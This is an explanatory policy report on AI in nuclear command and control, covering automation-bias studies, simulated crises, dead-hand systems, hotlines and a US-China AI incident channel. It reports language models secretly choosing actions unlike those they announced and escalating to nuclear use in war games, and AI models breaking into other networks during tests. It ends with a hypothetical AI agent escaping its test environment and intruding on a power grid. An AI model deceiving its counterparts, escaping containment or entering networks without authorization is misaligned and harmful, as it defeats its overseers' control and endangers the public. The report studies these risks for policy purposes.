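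Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

Those percentages include trials with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

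The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that distrust of algorithms is more common than automation bias. These figures are hard to interpret because, if the advice was right about half the time, they would mean that people rejected nearly all the correct advice they received. The count probably includes many people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

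A different result may matter more for nuclear warning. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the note described the adviser as well tested, and in 4.6% when it did not. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, which the researchers had randomized separately. Trusting such a description is sensible if it is true and the tests were realistic, which is doubtful for missile-warning software.

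The cadets were about 22 years old and were looking at pictures of planes, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a missile warning, where several teams compare evidence. The study also could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no alert. Military training plausibly made the difference, but the study does not prove it.

Past accidents show that people can trust computers too much or too little. In 2003, operators of American Patriot missile batteries relied on incorrect automated identifications in two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. Simply telling officers to distrust computers would therefore be a poor solution.

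### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Another way to study AI advice is to put language models in charge and see what they choose. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the source of the King's College London result that models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

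Each turn, the models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The 95% is the share of games, not of decisions, in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes rather than all-out attacks. A model threatened a full-scale nuclear attack in 76% of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 picked a lower level and a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

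GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games and every time in games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of the games with a deadline. This is relevant to launch decisions, which have very short deadlines. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

The game's rules encouraged escalation. In each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had escalated more, and a side that gained enough won outright. Every game had a winner, including those that reached all-out nuclear war. A model may have escalated simply because that was how to win. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that escalated them further, and accidents happened in 86% of games.

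The study had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Newer models have replaced all three models Payne tested, and 21 games are too few to compare the three precisely.

These games are weak evidence about what would happen if AI advised a real president, because nobody tested whether a human would take the advice. They are more useful for deciding how to test AI advisers. A military that tried GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have concluded that it was cautious, so tests of AI advisers for crises should include deadlines, losing positions and misleading information.

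### Ways to make control real

A country has no way to verify that humans control a rival's nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Satellites can photograph silos but can't inspect the software in a command system. Inspectors who could read that software's code would also learn how to attack the system, and engineers could change the code after the inspectors left. Proposals for stronger human control therefore tend to do more to protect a country from its own errors than to reassure its rivals.

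The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to make a binding commitment to human control and hold technical talks on automated firebreaks, which are barriers that stop an error from spreading. It is also working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and another think tank on a list of specific options, described in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*.

For example, a warning system could switch off its AI summary and show officers the raw data whenever radar and satellites disagreed. Another firebreak could stop any AI-written assessment from reaching nuclear planners until a named officer had traced its sources. Both would take time, and a firebreak triggered by mistake during a real attack could use up several of the few minutes the president has to decide. This is another reason to combine such measures with a policy of not launching on warning.

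Governments could describe their firebreaks to each other and demonstrate them on mock-ups. A physical barrier, such as a switch that someone has to turn by hand, would be easier to demonstrate than a few lines of code. In either case, a demonstration on a mock-up would not prove that the real system had the same barrier.

AI makes fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems harder to do well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers would also need to understand both AI and nuclear operations, but people who build advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A government can announce that it has completed a review and describe its methods, but others can't check how thorough the review was.

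Another proposal is to limit connections between nuclear and conventional systems. Shanahan recommends mapping every way AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision, and banning particular uses if the combined risk is too high. At a minimum, he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Fully separating the systems would be expensive and might deprive leaders of useful intelligence. It would also be very hard to verify, because a rival could see which satellites a country had but not where their data went.

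Common testing standards are easier to agree on, because a government can publish a standard without publishing its results. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command before anyone installs it. The Arms Control Association proposes requiring regular reports from military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, along with independent audits. Domestic auditors with security clearances could examine these tools thoroughly. Foreign governments would mostly have to rely on the auditors' reports, which might still be useful if the auditors had a record of publishing unfavorable findings.

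Fail-safe reviews and disclosure rules look like the best places to start, because a country can adopt them alone, without revealing its secrets, and reduce its own risk of error. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put human control into practice, according to the Arms Control Association.

### How much the pledges change

Skeptics doubt that the pledges prevent anything, since leaders do not want to let a machine make launch decisions. In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that ruling out an AI takeover of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch.

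The skeptics are largely right about the present. A pledge could matter more later, if a government came to fear that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond and began to consider fully automatic launch. Officials who opposed the change could then argue that it would break a public promise, and in the United States they might also have a legal argument. The benefit is modest, but governments give up almost nothing by making the pledges.

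A more difficult objection to extending the pledges to information is that AI might improve a rushed decision, and a rule that kept it out of warning and planning would lose that benefit. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, provided humans still make the critical judgments. The benefits and risks often come from the same features, according to the European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025). Software that merges sensor readings is one example.

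The word "informing" in the 2022 pledge can reasonably be read as allowing AI if people can see the evidence behind its conclusions and have enough time and skill to reject them. Under this reading, AI could flag a broken satellite or point out a civilian airliner to a panicking crew, but it could not give the president a probability of attack that nobody in the room could explain.

### Limits on AI outside nuclear weapons

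Human control of launch decisions mainly reduces a risk common to nuclear weapons and AI, that an AI error starts a nuclear war. It may also help with other AI risks by setting a precedent. Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not make the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and two years later Trump and Xi extended the idea to major military actions, according to Bessent. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump and Xi had also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety.

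The principle survived a change of American president and became broader. It is less clear whether the Lima statement helped produce the second agreement, because both governments had their own reasons to worry about military AI and might have reached the same position anyway.

A norm of keeping humans in control of nuclear launches could spread to other critical decisions, such as whether to shut down a national power grid. Grid operators could also use fail-safe reviews, disclosure of AI-written advice and tests under deadlines, much as a nuclear command could. These methods could prevent disasters unrelated to nuclear weapons.

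The agreement on nuclear decisions is a much weaker precedent for preventing loss of control. A promise by governments about who makes decisions does not stop a company from training a dangerous system or restrain AI agents that have already escaped their operators. Leaders also gave up nothing they wanted by making this promise, while limiting the training of powerful AI would require them to give up far more. The agreement shows that Washington and Beijing can set a limit on AI together, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept one that required major sacrifices.

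## Automatic nuclear retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and later proposals

A government that expected to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war would find a pledge of human control hardest to keep. The Soviet government feared such an attack in the 1970s, so it developed Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand. A dead hand is a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation, wholly or partly automatically, even if an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off.

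### From activation to launch

Blair (1993) revealed in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that a Soviet long-range missile launched on November 13, 1984, had transmitted the launch order to a second, which took off 40 minutes later. American intelligence had tracked both missiles, but the launches looked like a routine test. Blair pieced the system together from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials.

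Perimeter does nothing in normal times. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order until the national leadership sent a preliminary command. Leaders could send this command when they suspected an attack, and they might have done so fairly readily because it did not launch anything. The command also permitted a reserve command post to order a launch later, under certain conditions. By Blair's account, it contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles.

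Once active, the system uses sensors to detect nuclear explosions by measuring light, radioactivity, air pressure and ground tremors, according to Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a study for the research organization RAND. After detecting an explosion, the system checks whether it still has contact with the leadership and the General Staff, the top military command. If it does, it takes no further action, because the leaders can still decide whether to retaliate.

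If contact is lost, authority passes to duty officers in a hardened concrete globe deep underground. They can launch the command rockets, which broadcast the launch order by radio, only if three conditions are met: they have advance permission, there is evidence of nuclear strikes, and all communications are lost. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes a summary by David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the system.

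Blair describes these rockets waiting in silos or on mobile launchers up to 600 miles away. They would fly for about 30 minutes over the Soviet missile fields, and the nuclear missiles below would fire without any action by their crews. In the 1984 test, the second missile launched from its silo this way and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka Peninsula.

### How automatic it was

The accounts agree on the command rockets, which the 1984 flight showed to work, but differ on the officers' role. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest was "totally automated". In Barrett's account, a human operator makes the final decision. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the operators had, but he cites Soviet documents about a fully automatic mode. In the 1980s officials discussed switching this mode on in a period of threat and telling the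 adversary that they had done so. The idea had too little support among the leadership, and according to the documents the system never ran in that mode.

Podvig is probably more reliable on this point, because he draws on documents while Blair relied on interviews. But the practical difference may be small, because an officer who sees every launch condition confirmed on a console and can't reach anyone outside has very little basis for refusing to launch.

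The system's current status is also uncertain. In 2009, the journalist Nicholas Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has since described it as improved and functioning. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, also believes it is operational, according to Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. An article in War on the Rocks mentions media reports that Perimeter now uses AI, but outsiders have no good way to check this.

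### The case that Perimeter made war less likely

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so the system couldn't deter an enemy who didn't know about it. According to Barrett, it was meant mainly to reassure the Soviet side. Generals who were sure of retaliation would have less reason to demand a preemptive attack or a launch on warning.

Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, said the same in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009). Another of Thompson's sources said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads" (reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*). A leader with ten minutes to judge a radar warning could activate Perimeter and wait. If the warning was false, no bombs would fall and Perimeter would not launch any rockets.

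The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that Perimeter changed what leaders did. According to Podvig, Soviet planners had already decided in the late 1960s to ride out an attack before retaliating, so Perimeter supported an existing policy of restraint more than it created one. Russia has also kept the option of retaliating before an attack lands. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch, and a 2024 amendment extended this to massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks Moscow may simply want to keep attackers uncertain about how it would respond.

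Perimeter also creates new ways for a war to start by mistake. Barrett maps them with a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to combine. Russia would have to believe it was in a crisis and switch the system on, the sensors and communication checks would have to falsely indicate an attack, and the operator would have to let the launch proceed.

A large meteor could trigger Perimeter, because it releases light and pressure waves much as a nuclear weapon does. About once a year, a meteor explodes somewhere over the Earth with the energy of at least 20,000 tons of TNT. If these explosions are spread evenly over the Earth's surface, one would occur within 100 kilometers of Moscow roughly once in 16,000 years, and it could trigger Perimeter only if the system were switched on at the time.

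A more serious danger is an event that meets both conditions. A nuclear bomb planted by terrorists near Moscow, or an attack by a third country, could set off the sensors and cut the lines to headquarters. In Barrett's scenario, the officer in the bunker feels the blast and doesn't know that terrorists set off another bomb near Washington two minutes earlier. He has an hour to decide whether to launch at the United States.

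The United States dealt with the same fear by giving more people the authority to launch. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, military commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair calls this an American version of the doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry". A commander may notice something that sensors miss, but can also panic or disobey.

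### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack. A hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect. Three of their four options for the United States were to build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, such as mobile missiles, to plan to strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, and to put its own missiles close to its rivals to push them into arms control.

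The fourth option was to use AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and software would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch.

The proposed system differs from Perimeter more than the title suggests. Perimeter acts only after nuclear explosions have occurred and contact with the leadership has been lost. The proposed system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, possibly while the president was alive and reachable. That amounts to automated launch on warning, and it removes the delay on which the whole safety argument for Perimeter depends.

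Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged some of the difficulties, including that a program can't practice nuclear war repeatedly, as it can the board game Go. They thought AI was best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose a planned response, and said they cared more about the shrinking decision time than about which solution the government picked.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that decision time had not shrunk much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary missile, but over long distances it is slower, so it gives leaders more warning. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but can't reach a command center in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could hit Washington with little warning, but that has been true for decades.

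O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with wartime information. A Go program sees the whole board, but an enemy would feed a nuclear command system false data before a war and destroy many of its sensors during one. He preferred using AI to aid human decisions, along with cheaper ways to keep humans in command, such as mobile command posts and a presidential plane that can refuel in the air. Submarines could also carry a letter of last resort, a sealed instruction from the head of government to be opened if the country appears to have been destroyed.

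Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics had attacked a straw man. Field (2019), for example, had described the solution in *Strangelove redux* as giving AI "control over the launch button". That is a fair summary of the original article's fourth option, but the article also offered three others. Lowther added that people make mistakes too, and that layers of safeguards, rather than perfect individuals, have prevented nuclear accidents. AI would need similar layers, but safeguards take time, and the proposal was made because time was lacking.

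Lowther and McGiffin argued for the idea again in March 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks.

O'Brien's argument is stronger. Even if a president had only six minutes, responding in that time would be necessary only if American forces or commanders would be unable to retaliate later. Submarines at sea solve most of that problem, and better communications could solve much of the rest.

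### When a dead hand would lower the risk

The argument comes down to an inequality. Let F be the yearly chance that an enemy launches a first strike and E the yearly chance that the country with the dead hand launches by error. With 0 for the situation without the system and 1 for the situation with it, the system lowers nuclear risk only if

F₀ − F₁ > E₁ − E₀

In words, the chance of a first strike has to fall by more than the chance of a launch by error rises. E covers every kind of mistaken launch, including launch on warning after a false alarm, so E₁ can be lower than E₀ if the system makes leaders more patient. The table treats all nuclear wars as equally bad. Its numbers are all invented and are yearly chances out of 100,000.

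| Invented case | First strike, without → with | Launch by error, without → with | Total, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable state, secret system, leaders stop launching on warning | 20 → 20 | 10 → 4 | 30 → 24 |
| Vulnerable state, secret system, leaders still launch on warning | 20 → 20 | 10 → 13 | 30 → 33 |
| Vulnerable state, public system, leaders still launch on warning | 20 → 10 | 10 → 13 | 30 → 23 |
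| State with hidden submarines, public system, leaders still launch on warning | 2 → 1 | 10 → 13 | 12 → 14 |
| State with hidden submarines, AI that launches on warning | 2 → 1 | 10 → 30 | 12 → 31 |

The first two rows correspond to Perimeter as the Soviet Union ran it, and the difference between them comes entirely from how leaders behave. The last row is closest to the fourth option in Lowther and McGiffin's article. A state with hidden submarines can't gain much from automatic retaliation because few enemies would attack it anyway. In this example, even a system that prevented every first strike would lower the annual risk by only 2 in 100,000, so it would reduce the overall risk only if its errors added less than that.

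Testing could not show that a system was that reliable. If errors happen at random, it would take about 150,000 years of realistic operation without a failure to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of failure was below 2 in 100,000. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but they could not have measured whether they had achieved this.

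### Threats that remove one's own choice

A government might want a dead hand even if it fails this test, because the added danger can make its threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to make believable, since carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a contest to two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip might kill both, until the other gives in.

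Another common comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Putting missiles on high alert or giving junior officers launch authority also makes it harder for a country to back down, but somebody still has to choose to launch. A computer would carry out the threat even if it no longer made sense. The automatic mode that Soviet leaders rejected, which involved notifying the adversary, would have used the same kind of commitment for defense.

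*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation also makes aggressive threats more persuasive. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

In one version, Putin decides himself whether to launch. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order, and in the second, the automatic system is on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

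| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
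| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human-controlled one. Whichever version people read, between 42% and 47% still supported military action.

The second study softened the wording by dropping the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override.

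Oddly, automation made the politicians more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that voters would more readily accept backing down from an unprecedented automated threat. Each politician read both versions, in random order, while members of the public read only one, so some politicians may have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although that should also have raised their estimates of the danger. With 117 participants, chance could also explain some of the pattern.

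The researchers expected automation to provoke a backlash, such as more support for military spending, but found no significant difference between the two explicit threats. A third group read a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear use. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the public supported military spending more after an automated threat than after the vague one. The backlash therefore seems to come mostly from making an explicit nuclear threat.

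The biggest difference between the experiment and a real crisis is that participants knew the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a government would not share its code to prove this and could get some of the benefits by bluffing. They think a bluff might work because a rival need only believe that the system could be on. Recent advances in AI make a government's claim to have such a system more technically plausible than when they ran the surveys.

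The experiments are decent evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective, but weak evidence that a government would give up territory in response to an automated threat. A leader who wrongly expected such a threat to work could still build the system.

### What modern AI would change

Perimeter's rules were simple enough for an engineer to write down, so analysts can list the ways they could fail, as in Barrett's fault tree. A modern system could instead learn from examples and combine satellite images, radar, intercepted messages and news reports. It might recognize a meteor, or correctly attribute a single explosion in Moscow to a terrorist bomb. But its designers might not be able to explain its conclusions, and, like developers of AI for early warning, they would have few real examples to train it on.

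Simple rules can also fail badly. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the automatic flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The main new danger from AI is that it makes a wider range of automated decisions seem feasible. Soviet sensors could detect a bomb exploding but little else. A government may be tempted to launch earlier if software seems able to recognize an attack in progress, and to remove the officer from the bunker if the software seems to have good judgment.

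AI could also raise nuclear risk before anyone puts it into a nuclear system, by making governments more interested in a dead hand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. That confidence could fall if AI helped an enemy find submarines or kill leaders. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI suggests that the threat of assassination by AI-enabled drones could lead the United States to give launch authority to more people, and other countries to build dead hands.

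### What a ban would have to define and verify

Schwartz and Horowitz propose a multilateral treaty against automated nuclear launch, and each member would also write the treaty's terms into its own law. Existing pledges of human control lack the definitions such a treaty would need.

A treaty that only required a human somewhere in the process would allow Perimeter, because an officer could turn the final key. The treaty would therefore have to specify who may authorize a launch, and what that person must be able to see and refuse. It would also have to specify whether a decision made in advance counts as human authorization, because under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal a government could claim that the president had decided everything months before the attack.

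A good definition might require a named person to authorize each launch after the attack has begun. That person would need access to the evidence and a real option to do nothing. The definition could still allow machines to transmit the order, as Perimeter's command rockets do. The treaty would also need to cover systems that are built but switched off, because a government could activate one in minutes.

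Verification would be much harder because states keep their software secret, which is also the problem with checking a pledge of human control. Watching the command rockets would not help, since the same rocket could transmit an order from a president or from a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, but argue that a formal promise would make the consequences of cheating worse. States could also threaten sanctions against any country if intelligence agencies caught it building such a system.

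The physical measures for taking missiles off alert are more likely to be verifiable, and they would stop a computer from launching them by itself, whatever its code. But a state that fears losing its leaders and its missiles in a surprise attack would be the least willing to accept the delay these measures cause. Such a state would first need submarines or mobile missiles that can survive an attack, though its rivals may not welcome them.

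## Hotlines and other crisis communication channels

A hotline is a direct line between governments, kept ready for a crisis. Governments use it mainly to tell each other things that sensors can't detect, such as whether an attack was intended. A message from the White House might stop the officer in Barrett's Perimeter scenario from retaliating for a terrorist bomb, but the hotline would probably have failed along with his other communications.

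### What a hotline has to do

To help in a case like this, a hotline has to survive the attack and reach someone with the authority to stop a launch. That person has to be sure who sent the message and willing to answer it.

It is doubtful that hotlines would survive a major crisis. In 1965 a Finnish farmer plowed through the cable between Washington and Moscow. Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, an investigation of hotlines for donors, warns that today's lines combine old and modern equipment and may fail in a nuclear war, a cyberattack or a solar flare. The terminals are also close to obvious targets. Desmond Ball, an Australian defense scholar, found it ironic that the line would probably fail just before the deadliest phase of a nuclear war.

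Fixed terminals with their own encryption and operators make messages hard to forge, but the operators still have to find a leader who may be asleep or traveling. Engineers can make the channel more secure and leaders easier to reach, but a government can still choose not to answer.

### The Washington–Moscow line

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington handed telegrams to a messenger and hoped he would go straight to the Western Union office. Nikita Khrushchev once replied to President Kennedy over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. A hotline between Washington and Moscow opened the following August. It carried typed text because officials feared that live conversation through interpreters would cause mistakes and arguments. In 1971 the two governments agreed to move it to satellites, and they later added fax and email.

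Neither government has published a full list of the hotline's uses. The best-documented case is the Six-Day War of 1967, because all the hotline messages from it are now public. Founders Pledge classified about 86% of them as attempts to manage the crisis, 5% as threats or escalation and the rest as mixed or unclear. These figures don't measure the messages' effects, and historians disagree about the effects of even single messages. On June 10, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin threatened military action. Ball thought the exchange that followed may have prevented a confrontation, while a later study concluded that it made the crisis worse.

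Other cases are no clearer. In December 1984 the Soviet Union reportedly used the line to warn that a missile launched by mistake seemed to be heading for Hamburg, though it crashed in Finland. If true, this is an excellent example of a hotline working, but Ball seems to have taken the story from a British tabloid. Neither side is known to have used the line in November 1983, when Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations for an attack. India and Pakistan reportedly did not use their hotline in March 2022, after India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan.

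Washington and Moscow also agreed in 1987 to set up nuclear risk reduction centers. The centers mostly exchange routine, fixed-format notices about events such as missile tests, so that each side's warning crews know what to expect. Such notices help only if they reach those crews, and Norway's 1995 notice to Russia did not.

### Why China has not answered

China has more hotlines than any other country but does not use them reliably. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, complained that the hotlines had "just rung, kind of endlessly in empty rooms." In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American calls, although a direct line had linked the two presidents since the late 1990s.

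Beijing has also closed channels deliberately. It suspended several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two governments later restored the suspended talks and promised calls between regional commanders, according to the United States Institute of Peace.

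Analysts usually offer two further explanations. A Chinese officer may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. Beijing also objects to American patrols near its coast and may not want to make them safer. The first problem might shrink if both sides agreed in advance on messages that an officer could send without permission. The second is a policy disagreement that better equipment would not solve.

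### Founders Pledge's investigation

According to Founders Pledge, a hotline can help leaders calm a crisis, keep a war limited once it has started, or agree to end it. The case for the first use is weaker than it was in 1963, because leaders now have many fast ways to reach each other. Nobody has tested the other two uses in a nuclear war, but they may matter more, because ordinary phones and the internet could be down during one.

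The investigation illustrates this with a rough calculation that assumes a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war escalates and kills a billion people instead of a million. A hotline that could survive the fighting would prevent one in a thousand of those escalations, cutting the 20% to 19.98%.

expected lives saved per year = 0.01 × 0.0002 × about 1 billion ≈ 2,000

The result depends entirely on the assumption that the hotline helps. If it made escalation more likely by the same tiny amount, the calculation would show 2,000 extra deaths per year. According to the investigation, it is unclear whether the hotline makes escalation more or less likely. Countries may set up hotlines when their relations are improving anyway, so a peaceful outcome doesn't prove that the line helped.

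Founders Pledge concluded that new hotlines are "an unlikely candidate for effective philanthropy", mainly because the most dangerous pairs of rivals already have them. It recommended first finding out why China does not answer hotline calls and whether hotlines work. One cheap way to test whether they work would be to simulate a crisis in which only some teams, chosen at random, have a working line. With 100 to 200 players, this would cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000.

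### The agreement on an AI channel

Christian Ruhl, who wrote that investigation, later argued for a US-China hotline for AI incidents. In one of his examples, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US government wants to tell Chinese forces that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system from a third country's leading lab is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments may have only minutes to respond together.

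His two positions are mostly compatible. The investigation objected to duplicating existing lines, and there was no dedicated line for AI incidents. But its doubts about whether Beijing would answer apply equally to an AI line.

Both governments have since accepted the idea. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, they announced that they would set up a communication channel for such incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported China's confirmation. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

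By late 2026, the United States and China had agreed on the channel, but there was no public sign that anyone could use it. Bessent was still describing it as a plan on November 10 (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the two governments had not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Xi called for coordination on AI safety and Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

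Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and would not slow AI development in either country. She thinks it is better judged as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. By that standard, the missing details matter a great deal, because a channel won't reduce much confusion if nobody knows when to use it.

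### A worked example: the runaway agent

AI systems have already broken into networks that nobody told them to attack. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their software had unexpectedly entered other companies' networks during internal tests. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ*, from the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), adds that developers were slow to discover attacks by American models on targets in the United States and Mexico.

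Suppose that an American company is testing an AI agent on hacking tasks, and at 2:00 the agent escapes its test environment. By 2:40 it is inside the network of a Chinese electricity company that also supplies a missile base. Chinese engineers see an intruder working through rented American servers, using techniques that resemble those of American intelligence. The base loses power at 3:10. The company that built the agent doesn't notice anything until 4:00, and the US government has even less information than the company.

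Beijing should therefore open the exchange with a question. Its message could list the addresses the intruder was using and ask whether Washington knew about the operation and could stop it. This would not fit the channel well as Bessent has described it, in which each government warns the other about incidents involving its own models. Chinese officials waiting for an American warning would not get one until at least 50 minutes after the power failed.

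A duty officer in Washington could send a first reply within minutes, before anyone understood what had happened:

*We received your message at 3:20. We have not yet identified this activity and are investigating. We are asking the owner of the servers to disconnect them. We will write again by 3:50, even if we have nothing new.*

An American officer using a hotline to Beijing should not deny US responsibility for an incident before its cause is known, because a secret American operation might turn out to be the cause, and a false denial would make Beijing doubt every later message. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University, proposes a military hotline on which a government could describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

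Once the company confirmed that the agent was its own, a more senior official would have to send a fuller message, because that message would commit the government to a position. It should state when the agent escaped, what the company had told it to do, which Chinese networks it had probably entered, and how to shut it out.

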